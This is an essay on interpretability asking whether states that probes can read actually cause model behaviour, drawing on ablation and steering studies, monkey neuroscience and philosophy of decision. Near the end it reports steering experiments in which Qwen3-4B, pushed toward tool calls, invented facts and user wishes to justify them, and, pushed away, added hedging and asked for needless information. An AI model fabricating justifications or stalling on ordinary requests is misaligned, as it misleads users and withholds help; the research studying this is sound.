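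The probe might instead detect a by-product, such as a copy of the verdict in activations that no later layer uses. Or the activations may already have had their effect, so changing them would no longer change the output. Similarly, a handwritten draft still shows what a letter said after someone has typed and posted it, but editing the draft no longer changes the letter.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports what may be leftover information of this kind in a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still pick out speech sounds from the model's top layers, but speech sounds contributed almost nothing to a reconstruction of those layers' activations. This information therefore takes up little of the activations, but the network may still use it, because a small part of the activations can have a large effect.

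To test whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations. If **q** is that direction, with length 1, they replace the activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − (**q** · **h**) **q**.

This sets the value along **q** to 0 and changes nothing else. If the network then behaves differently, something along **q** was affecting its behaviour.

### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

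Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe into components to see which ones mattered. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". A probe direction from earlier research separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. If **w** is the probe's direction, **d**ᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ how active that feature is, the probe's reading is roughly

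**w** · **h** ≈ Σ fᵢ (**w** · **d**ᵢ).

They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how much a tiny change in each feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have given fewer than one. They then removed 16 features at a time.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
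|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's reading, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the features near the top of both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. So researchers can't tell which features the model uses from the probe's weights alone.

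The top row shows that the result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, because the features that contributed most to the probe's reading also had the largest effect on the answers. Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores activity: a feature with **w** · **d** = 3 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.3 to the reading, while one with **w** · **d** = 1 and an activity of 4 adds 4. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers flipped. The probe therefore did read something the model used, mixed with things that affected the answers much less.

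### A count that has already been passed on

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clearer separation in a vision transformer, a network that treats the patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens. They trained it to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles in an image, which it learned to do perfectly. The network also has a summary token, and its answer comes from that token after the twelfth and last layer.

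They paired an image of two shapes, A and B, with the same image without B. In the early layers, copying B's activations into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's activations had the same effect, although A was in both images, so A's activations must by then have depended on what else was in the image. Yet probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens much less accurately in the middle layers than in the final ones.

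In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer affected the answer. By the middle layers, a probe could also recover the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the summary token is still receiving information from the shapes, so the network partly overwrites whatever an experimenter copies into it. By the final layers, it has stopped receiving this information. This must be true after the last layer, because the answer depends only on the summary token and no layers remain to move information into it from the shapes.

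The middle layers also show that a weak probe is not good evidence that activations have no effect. When the researchers copied the activations of three shapes from a four-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose but never reached 4, so the information in those layers was imprecise.

### Counting brackets or looking them up

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied networks small enough for them to find the step that determined the output. Each network had two layers with one attention head, and learned to continue sequences of nested brackets. After "( [ {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because the curly bracket was the last to open. The depth at that point is 3, since three brackets are still open.

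A probe's estimates of depth, the number of brackets still open, had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. But on four harder versions of the task, removing the depth directions did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Sharma and colleagues then blocked the attention from each closing position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position. The networks seem to choose a closing bracket by looking up the matching opening bracket, which doesn't require knowing the depth.

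However, the accuracy measure covered only the choice of closing bracket, which doesn't depend on depth. Depth does determine when a sequence can end, which is only at depth 0, and when the next bracket has to be a closing one, which is at the maximum depth. A network could use depth to predict these things, and the measure would not detect it.

The directions the probes found also seem to matter at an earlier step. When the researchers removed them from the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell from nearly 1 by between 0.78 and 0.89. The probes had read the final layer, so removing the directions there may have come too late to affect the output.

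### Readable from the start of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when during training a readable direction becomes one that researchers can use to steer the model. The experiments used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. On four kinds of task, a probe could recover the target information almost perfectly in every model after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models' own answers took much longer to reflect that information. The score for the largest model's answers rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the end of training.

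Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the result with the effects of random directions of the same size:

z = (e − μ) / σ.

Here e is the average change in how strongly the model favours the right answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that change for random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, z was between −2 and 2. It was below −2 in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and above 2 in one. Stronger pushes did not produce an effect where weaker ones had none.

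Chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside that range, so five is not strong evidence that steering ever worked or backfired. Representations never reliably became causal on this test, although they "become readable before they become causal" according to the paper's subtitle. The experiment supports the claim that a direction can be readable throughout training without becoming useful for steering. This is less certain for the two largest models, whose noise floor of about 0.03 was roughly twice the biggest effect Xun found in a model of any size.

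### Silencing neurons that track a choice

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem for longer, and later experiments suggest a different interpretation of one of their best-known null results. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing rises or falls as evidence for a choice builds up.

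The researchers measured how closely firing tracked choices using choice probability, which is 0.5 if a neuron's activity does not help predict the monkey's choice once the stimulus is taken into account. It averaged 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. They then injected a drug that silences neurons. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing part of LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. Injections into LIP did make the monkeys less likely to look towards the affected side when they were free to choose either target, so the drug was affecting LIP.

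In these experiments, the silenced LIP neurons covered one of the targets, not the moving pattern. Katz and colleagues noted that silencing neurons that covered the pattern might reveal more about what LIP does. The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* describes a later experiment by Yang Zhou and David Freedman, in which monkeys looked towards a green spot for one direction of motion and a red spot for the opposite. Silencing LIP made their decisions worse until the drug wore off. Freedman concluded that LIP contributes more to interpreting what the monkey sees than to choosing where it looks.

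Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, found an effect even when the moving pattern was on the unaffected side. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier study and examined the first 100 trials separately. Two of their monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets appeared first. All four chose the target on the affected side less often than before.

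This bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the 2016 study, it also weakened from session to session. Other neurons had apparently taken over. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left more neurons working nearby, which could have compensated faster.

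Signals recorded at a single site can also include both causes of behaviour and by-products. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical fluctuations in MT and another visual area, V4, before and after silencing the local neurons. After silencing, the choice probability of fluctuations at 70 to 150 cycles per second fell from 0.521 to 0.501, while that of fluctuations at 30 to 70 cycles per second fell from 0.526 to 0.521. Silent neurons can't send signals to other areas, so the slower fluctuations must reflect input from elsewhere and couldn't have affected the monkeys' choices through these neurons. The faster fluctuations might have affected them. The effects are small, but a probe that used both kinds of fluctuation would mix a possible cause with a by-product.

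### What a null result shows

A null result is good evidence against a causal role only if the experiment would probably have detected one. By Bayes' rule, finding no effect multiplies the odds that a state is idle by

P(no effect | idle) / P(no effect | cause).

Suppose we start with even odds that a state is idle, and that the experiment finds no effect in 95% of idle states. If it misses a real cause 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and a finding of no effect raises the probability that the state is idle to about 90%. If it misses a real cause 60% of the time, the probability rises only to about 61%.

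Researchers can miss a cause if something else compensates when they remove it, as other neurons seem to have done for LIP. Sharma and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they trained four small networks to make verbs agree with their subjects. When they blocked attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer, three of the networks did no better than chance. The fourth also got information about the subject through its first layer, and failed only when they blocked both routes. Someone who studied only the second layer of that network would have underestimated the role of attention to the subject.

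In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing a direction from either the early or the late layers of Emu3, a model trained on text and images, hurt much the same set of tasks. Both groups of layers may therefore hold copies of the same information.

The experimenter may also remove the wrong direction. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ = s + n and a₂ = n, where s is the signal (+1 or −1) and n is noise between −0.4 and 0.4. A probe can recover the signal perfectly from a₁ − a₂. The network instead answers "yes" whenever a₁ + a₂ is above 0, which also gives the right answer every time. If s = 1 and n = 0.2, the activations are (1.2, 0.2), and removing the probe's direction changes them to (0.7, 0.7). The difference is now 0, so the probe can no longer read the signal, but the sum is still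 1.4, so the network still answers "yes". Steering along the probe's direction wouldn't change the sum either, even though the network's answer depends on the signal.

Experimenters sometimes create activations so unusual that they reveal little about the network's normal behaviour. In the largest Pythia model after 1,000 training steps, activations typically had a size of 0.038 along the probe's direction. Xun's standard push added 1, about 26 times as much. Even if steering seems useless or harmful with such a large push, smaller and more natural differences along the same direction might still affect behaviour.

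Setting a value to 0 can also have a one-sided effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared features, they flipped 86 of the 710 answers that had been "True" but only 4 of the 90 that had been "False". A test using only the "False" answers would have shown very little effect.

Removal can also do too much damage to be informative. Zhang and colleagues studied two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing a direction from the generation pathway mainly hurt spatial reasoning, even on text-only tasks. Spatial information was also readable in the understanding pathway, but removing it there damaged other abilities too, so we can't tell from that result whether the models use this information for spatial reasoning in particular.

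Researchers can make a null result more convincing by showing that the same method works elsewhere, as Katz and colleagues did with MT and the free-choice task. Researchers should also report how large an effect they could have missed. The LIP figures in the 2016 study are compatible with anything from a slight improvement in sensitivity to a loss of roughly 9%. That range rules out an average effect as large as the one in MT, but not a small effect, or a large one that lasted only a few trials.

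### Does an idle readout explain anything?

If researchers rule out all these possibilities and conclude that a readout is idle, it can still help them predict what the network will do. It may also be evidence about how the network works. For example, the count in the late shape tokens is evidence that information about the count had spread through the image, but it doesn't help explain the network's answer.

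An idle readout does not program for an outcome in Jackson and Pettit's sense. A programming state, like an idle readout, does not itself produce the outcome, but it ensures that something is present that does. For a belief, this is its realizer, so changing the belief by changing its realizer can change what a person does. The realizer of an idle readout is a value along some direction in the activations, and changing that value does not change the output.

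Removing one realizer of a higher-level state may not show whether that state drives behaviour. If the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) helps to represent that the evidence favours the left target, and other areas take over when it is silenced, the monkey may still be in the same higher-level state and make the same choice. List and Menzies would expect this if the higher-level state is the difference-maker and LIP activity is only one way to realize it. To test whether the state drives the choice, experimenters would have to change which target the evidence is represented as favouring in every area that could guide the choice.

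Whether a readable state drives behaviour can also depend on how broadly we define it. "The network encodes a count of 2" could describe either the summary token or the late shape tokens. An experimenter could leave a 2 in the shape tokens, put a 3 in the summary token, and get the answer 3. The network would still encode a 2, so the broadly defined state doesn't ensure the answer 2. "The summary token encodes a count of 2 after the last layer" comes much closer to ensuring it. A probe could be equally accurate on either kind of token, so its accuracy wouldn't show which determines the answer.

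## What would make an internal state a decision

A state can drive what a model does without being a decision. The toxic persona feature changed GPT-4o's answers, but it is more like a character trait than a decision. Philosophers and computer scientists have several criteria for decisions, and different states meet different criteria.

To compare them, imagine a language model that can search the web. A user asks whether the town museum is open on Monday. The model reasons for a few sentences and then searches. Five things might be its decision to search:

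- the encoded request, meaning the activations that record what the user asked;
- a standing disposition in the weights to check facts that may have changed;
- an early leaning, meaning activations at the end of the prompt from which a probe can predict the search;
- the state at the end of reasoning, meaning the activations at the last token of the chain of thought;
- the output token that begins the search request.

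Suppose the leaning influences the reasoning, but the reasoning sometimes reverses it. Suppose also that the model nearly always does what its activations favour at the end of the reasoning. Real models may not work this way, but these assumptions make the criteria easier to compare.

### The variable someone sets

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, not by what they would be evidence for. Someone who wants dry weather has no reason to push a barometer's needle up, although high readings go with dry weather. If D is the decision and U is how good the outcome is, the theory recommends the option d with the highest value of

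Σ u · P(U = u | do(D = d)).

The decision is therefore the variable that the chooser sets. In influence diagrams, decisions are squares, chance variables are circles, and utilities are diamonds. An arrow into a square shows what the chooser knows.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right on ice. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. The diagram of this example contains a rule for where the mouse ends up, given its choice, but no rule for the choice itself, which the mouse is free to make.

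In the museum example, the output token is the natural variable to put in the square, because the software acts on it. But training has already fixed the rule that completely determines this token from the weights, the text so far and a random number, so the model has no choice left to make.

That someone could set the token from outside doesn't distinguish it as a decision, because researchers can also set the early leaning or the encoded request. As Kenton and colleagues point out, intervening on almost any variable in such a diagram changes the outcome.

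Alternatively, we could say that the choice happens when training selects the rule, and that the model only carries it out. If developers train the model with a search tool that returns false results, it may learn to search less. If the tool starts returning false results only after training, the model will keep searching unless something alerts it. A person's brain may determine her actions as completely as the rule determines the model's, yet an influence diagram can still help her choose. The diagram helps because whoever draws it already assumes which variable she can set, so we can't use it to identify which internal state is a decision.

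### Rules that adapt to consequences

Kenton and colleagues try to discover the decisions in a system by experiment. Roughly, they count a variable as a decision if changing the outcomes of actions would change the rule that produces it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the mouse example without the ice, the ordinary variables are D, whether the mouse goes left or right, and U, whether it gets the cheese. D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing a side, and Ũ is how getting the cheese depends on the side it chooses.

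1. An experimenter puts the cheese on the right in 90% of trials and lets the mouse learn. It goes right.
2. She then puts the cheese on the right in only 10% of trials and lets the mouse learn again. It goes left. Changing Ũ has changed D̃, so she draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃.
3. Finally, she gives the mouse cheese in 80% of trials wherever it goes, then reduces this to 20%. The mouse has no reason to change sides, so D̃ no longer responds to Ũ.

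The last step shows that the mouse's rule responded to the cheese only because the mouse's choice affected whether it got any. So D is a decision and U is a utility. By contrast, covering a lawn changes how wet the rain makes it but not when it rains, so rainfall is not a decision.

The result of this test depends on whether we include the process that created the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its creation process. Similarly, they count the trained policy of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent only when its training is included.

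But some trained systems do adapt. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tested agents on sets of five variables whose causal connections changed in every episode. The agents explored by intervening, then received a goal, and matched an expert's actions better than simple heuristics did. Similarly, the museum model might stop searching if the user said the tool was returning last year's opening hours.

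Whether this meets the criterion depends on what we count as the model's rule. The rule that maps a question about opening hours to an output has changed, but the rule that maps the whole conversation to an output hasn't, because the conversation includes the user's warning. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when someone tells them about new consequences, so it would be hard to deny that the model can qualify in the same way.

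The test has a different problem when we apply it to states inside the model. Suppose developers stop rewarding searches. Further training could change the rules that produce the output token, the state at the end of reasoning, the early leaning or even the encoded request, since a change in any of these could prevent a search. All four would count as decisions, but the disposition would not, because it is part of the rules.

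The test also requires researchers to change one variable's rule without changing the rules for the others. A language model uses the same weights at every token position, so training that changes how it forms the early leaning will usually change how it forms the later state too.

Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables we include in the diagram. If we leave a decision out, its effects may be classified as decisions instead. They discuss a learning system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A coarse diagram of this system contains only one agent. In a more detailed diagram, the critic's prediction and the actor's action are decisions by two different agents. This makes sense because the critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately, while the actor's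 is to choose actions the critic rates highly. But training shapes all the museum model's states for the same reward, so the test gives no reason to single out one of them as a decision.

Later work has used the same kind of adaptation for another purpose. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) starts with a known decision and a known utility, and recovers the causal structure of the agent's surroundings. In one example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a pain drug to patients who may have two diseases. An experimenter who can cure or cause the diseases, but not observe them, can work out how they are related from changes in the doctor's prescriptions alone. In simulations, this worked well even when the agents' choices were some way from optimal. However, someone has to identify the decision before the method can be used.

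### Settling a question

Philosophers of action usually start with what deciding is like for a person. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) describes deciding to do something as a momentary action of forming an intention to do it, in response to uncertainty about what to do. When he unlocks his office door in the morning, he does so intentionally but doesn't decide to, because he isn't uncertain about what to do. On this account, a decision is an event that forms an intention, and an intention is a state that can also arise without a decision.

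The philosopher Michael Bratman added an account of what intentions do once formed. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists several marks of intention from his work: an intention has to fit with the person's other intentions, is fairly stable, ends deliberation, and resists reconsideration.

By this standard, the museum model decides to search when its reasoning settles the question, and the state at the end of reasoning is the resulting intention. The early leaning doesn't qualify, because the reasoning can still reverse it. But if the model always searched for opening hours, it would have no question to settle. Its early leaning might then be like Mele's intention to unlock his door, which causes an action without a decision.

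Libet's experiments on wrist movements raised a similar question about timing. Libet placed the decision at the start of the readiness potential. Mele argues that there is no good reason to place it there, and that the evidence puts it nearer the time of the reported urge. Activity that predicts an action may be a step towards a decision that hasn't happened yet.

Researchers could test how resistant a model is to reconsideration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the museum model searches 90% of the time. Adding "the hours haven't changed in years" to the prompt reduces this to 40%, while adding it after the reasoning reduces it only to 80%. The later state may be more resistant, or the sentence may have had less effect there because the model had no chance to reason about it. A fairer test would let the model continue reasoning after the new sentence in both cases.

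It is also unclear how strongly an intention must resist change. Williams analyzed how a language model plans the last word of a rhyming couplet. When the model seemed committed to ending with "hat", the alternative "cat" still influenced the rest of the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model's plans lack the commitment of human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a fallback in mind. For example, a woman may choose a station that also has buses while still intending to take the train. So the influence of an alternative doesn't by itself show a lack of commitment. If the model often changed its plan for no reason, that would be stronger evidence.

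### Reading attitudes from mechanisms or behaviour

We could try to read all of a model's beliefs, goals and intentions from its internal states instead of testing for decisions directly. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers would need to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be true, and not just the concepts active in the model. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model might also represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it wants to cause one.

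His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time and would be in a network's activations, from dispositional ones, which would be in its weights.

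To work out what a state represents, it helps to know what it correlates with under suitable conditions (its information) and what it makes the system do (its use). In the museum model, the encoded request carries information about what the user wants, so it resembles a judgement. The disposition resembles a lasting goal. The state at the end of reasoning leads to the search, so it is the best candidate for an intention to search. The early leaning might be a weaker goal if it steers the reasoning towards searching. Chalmers doesn't give a separate test for decisions, but a new intention in the log would be a natural sign of a decision.

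The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to produce such a log. Researchers can train a probe to detect whether a square on a game board is black because they can check the board, but they have no similar record of a model's goals. Chalmers accepts this, and he also accepts that there is no complete theory of what gives internal states their content.

Friedman and Duede object that the same internal evidence can fit several attitudes. Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. A builder may accept the highest estimate of a project's cost when planning her budget, without believing that it will cost that much. Her acceptance depends on what is at stake, while her belief should depend only on the evidence. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be detecting belief or acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary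 the stakes and the evidence and see how the model's behaviour changed.

Friedman and Duede say, borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They want researchers to begin by varying models' training, instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and observing what the models do. They think this could answer many practical questions without settling whether models have mental states.

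If we say that the museum model has decided to search, that should help us predict what it will do. For example, the model might try another website if the first search fails, and stop if the user then supplies the opening hours. We couldn't predict either behavior from knowing only that the model tends to search after questions about opening hours. Such behavior would be evidence that the model as a whole has decided to search, but it wouldn't show which of the five candidates is the decision.

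Behaviour can also mislead. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous database. It could behave just like someone who had made a decision, without having made one. Millière and Buckner recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with experiments on internal mechanisms. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also think that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but inconclusive evidence about the dispositions.

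These views are less opposed than they look, because Friedman and Duede don't reject work on mechanisms, and Chalmers's principle of use concerns what a state leads a system to do. Behaviour is the better guide to whether a model has formed an intention, but finding the state that realizes the intention requires examining the model's internals.

### Decisions as abstractions

According to the cognitive neuroscientist Thomas James, looking for the decision that causes an action is a mistake. The argument of James, in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, which the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* published in 2026 after a 2025 preprint, has three main steps:

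1. Only physical things can cause physical things, and actions are physical.
2. A decision is a private mental phenomenon. It is an abstract description of activity in the nervous system, so it isn't physical.
3. Decisions therefore cannot cause actions. Neural activity causes both, which is why they occur together.

He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which nobody can move without moving some part of the object. Similarly, he would say that a university's president sent the police to a protest, though people may say the university did, because "the university" is only an abstract description of people and buildings.

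The comparison with a centre of gravity doesn't fit step 3. Once an object's parts are in place, nothing more has to happen for its centre of gravity to be where it is, so it is not a separate effect of where the parts are. If decisions are like this, they are not by-products of neural activity in the way that a barometer reading is a by-product of pressure.

A centre of gravity can also make a difference to what happens. A parked bus tips over sideways when the slope reaches an angle θ for which

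tan θ = w/h,

where w is half the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its centre of gravity. If w is 1.2 metres and h is 1.5 metres, it tips at about 39 degrees. Moving luggage from the roof to the hold might lower h to 1.2 metres, and the bus would then stay upright until 45 degrees. It doesn't matter which bags the driver moves, as long as h ends up the same. On Woodward's version of interventionism, the height of the centre of gravity is therefore a cause of the tipping. James could answer that it doesn't produce the tipping, but then his conclusion depends on the same view of causation as Kim's.

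A different reply is program explanation, which holds that a decision ensures that some neural activity produces the action. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James agrees that decisions exist and that talking about them is "very helpful in terms of describing behavior". If program explanation is right, decisions are more than helpful descriptions, because if one pattern of neural activity had not produced the action, another would have.

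But program explanation is no reply to James's empirical claim that the brain has no separate decision process between sensing and acting. If nothing in the brain realizes a decision, there is no decision that could ensure anything. His example is a robot that follows walls as if it had a strategy, although it has just a few simple sensory and motor modules and nobody built a decision process into it. The robot shows that behaviour can look deliberate without a decision behind it, but not that human behaviour is like this.

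A decision also doesn't need its own stage or place in the brain. *No Central Executive?* (Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) discusses how decisions could form through activity across several brain areas, and such activity could realize a decision. James's preprint leaves out tasks that involve long reasoning, which are the closest human comparison to the museum model.

An experiment could not show that only the neural activity, and not the decision, causes the action, because nobody can separate a decision from the neural activity that realizes it. Mele thinks that, for scientific purposes, evidence that the physical correlates of intentions cause actions can count as evidence that intentions cause them.

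### The five candidates compared

The criteria give these results under the assumptions about the museum model. The row for frozen weights assumes that the model receives no information that the consequences have changed.

| Criterion | Encoded request | Standing disposition | Early leaning | End of reasoning | Output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variable the chooser sets | No, it is information | No, it is part of the rule | No | No | Yes |
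| Its rule adapts to consequences, with frozen weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Its rule adapts to consequences, with training included | Yes | No, it is part of the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It settles a question and resists reopening | No | No | No, reasoning can reverse it | Yes, as the resulting intention | No, it carries out the intention |
| Attitudes read from mechanisms | No, a judgement | No, a lasting goal | Perhaps, as a weak goal | Yes, an intention | No, an action |
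| Behaviour across situations | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Sceptical view | No | No | No | No | No |

The state at the end of reasoning usually matches the output token, but the two can differ. Suppose that after reasoning, the model gives a 90% probability to the token that begins a search and 10% to one that begins a direct answer, and the software randomly picks the answer token. The model decided to answer if the decision is the output token, but if deciding means settling a question, it decided to search and the random pick prevented it, much as someone might reach for one lift button and press another.

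The model's next steps could help us choose between these descriptions. If it breaks off its answer and searches after all, an intention to search would explain why. If it finishes the answer, the evidence is weaker, because the model may never have had a stable intention, or the unexpected token, now part of its input, may have changed the intention it had.

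## Early signs of a choice in reasoning models

The museum model is a made-up example, but researchers have found something like its early leaning in real reasoning models. They can often use activations at the end of a prompt to predict what a model will do after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The state they detect could be a decision, which settles the action before the reasoning begins. It could be a disposition, which favours one action but can still be overturned by the reasoning. It could be a structuring state, which sets how the model responds to what it finds while reasoning. Or it could be a by-product, which tracks something relevant, such as the kind of request, without affecting what the model does.

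### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions. In the first, When2Call, each question comes with a list of tools, which may be empty. Depending on the question, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The second, BFCL, mixes simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool can. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the model called a tool.

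They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random example with a tool call above a random example without one. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored over 0.9 for both models on both sets, and over 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the scores dropped noticeably, but by the end they were close to 1.

Each position had its own probe, so the drop shows only that the activations at those positions were less informative, not that the models began to reconsider. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary linear probes did little better than chance at predicting a model's final answer from points within its reasoning, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. The information may still have been available at other positions, so the drop doesn't count against an early decision.

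The early probe's predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the later predictions almost always matched what the model did. In the other cases, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed what the model was going to do. These cases could help most in telling a decision from a disposition, but the agreement figure can't be used to separate probe errors from changes made by the reasoning. Early agreement was lower in a third model, GPT-OSS-20B.

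The by-product reading is also still possible at this stage, because a probe trained on tool calls might only detect that the request needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes trained to predict need instead of action scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. When two Llama models had to reason before acting, tool-calling performance fell from 79.5% to 31.2% in one and from 83.1% to 47.9% in the other. The probe still scored above 0.9, so information about need can be present when the model fails to act on it.

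*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses separate probes for need and for action, which is a good way to address the concern that an action probe might only be detecting need. A more direct check would be to test an action probe only on mistakes, where the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed. A probe that detected only need would get these cases wrong.

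### Steering throughout the reasoning

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning, using the usual difference of averages. For each model and set of questions, they then tried to suppress calls in 100 examples where the model normally made one, and to induce calls in 100 where it normally didn't.

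| Model and questions | Strengths (α) | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

(Elsewhere the paper reports 45 suppressed calls, not 49, for the strongest steering on Qwen3-4B and When2Call.) As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size that separated true from false in an unrelated logic task. This flipped no actions. The tool-call direction therefore has a causal effect that isn't explained by merely disturbing the model's activations.

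However, the researchers added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it generated, not only at the position the vector came from. This included the tokens where the model finally called a tool or answered. A flip could therefore come from changing the early state, from adding the vector during the reasoning, or from adding it at the moment of the call. These results show that the direction affects tool calls, but not that the early state alone determines them.

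The results suggest that the early state often doesn't settle the action. The researchers also steered Qwen3-4B with its reasoning turned off. On When2Call, the strongest steering then suppressed only 18% of calls and induced only 29%, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning. If the early state settled the action and the reasoning merely followed, we would expect steering to work about as well without the reasoning. When the model reasons, the steering vector has hundreds of extra tokens to act on.

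When the models were not steered, they reasoned longer on the examples that later flipped under the strongest push than on those that resisted. This held in all eight combinations of model, question set and direction, although in one the difference was tiny. With Qwen3-4B steered toward calls on When2Call, for example, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens. Longer reasoning may be a sign that the matter was less settled, in which case steering mostly changed decisions that were already close. This fits a disposition better than a decision that is already firm in every case.

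### The text that follows a flip

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare each steered response with the normal one. The two judges agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. For instance, one user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

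Suppressed calls usually looked different, with extra hedging as the main change in 18 of the 27 flips that the judges agreed about for the same model and questions. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally called a search tool at once. With steering, its output included doubts about whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and ended with a request for more information from the user.

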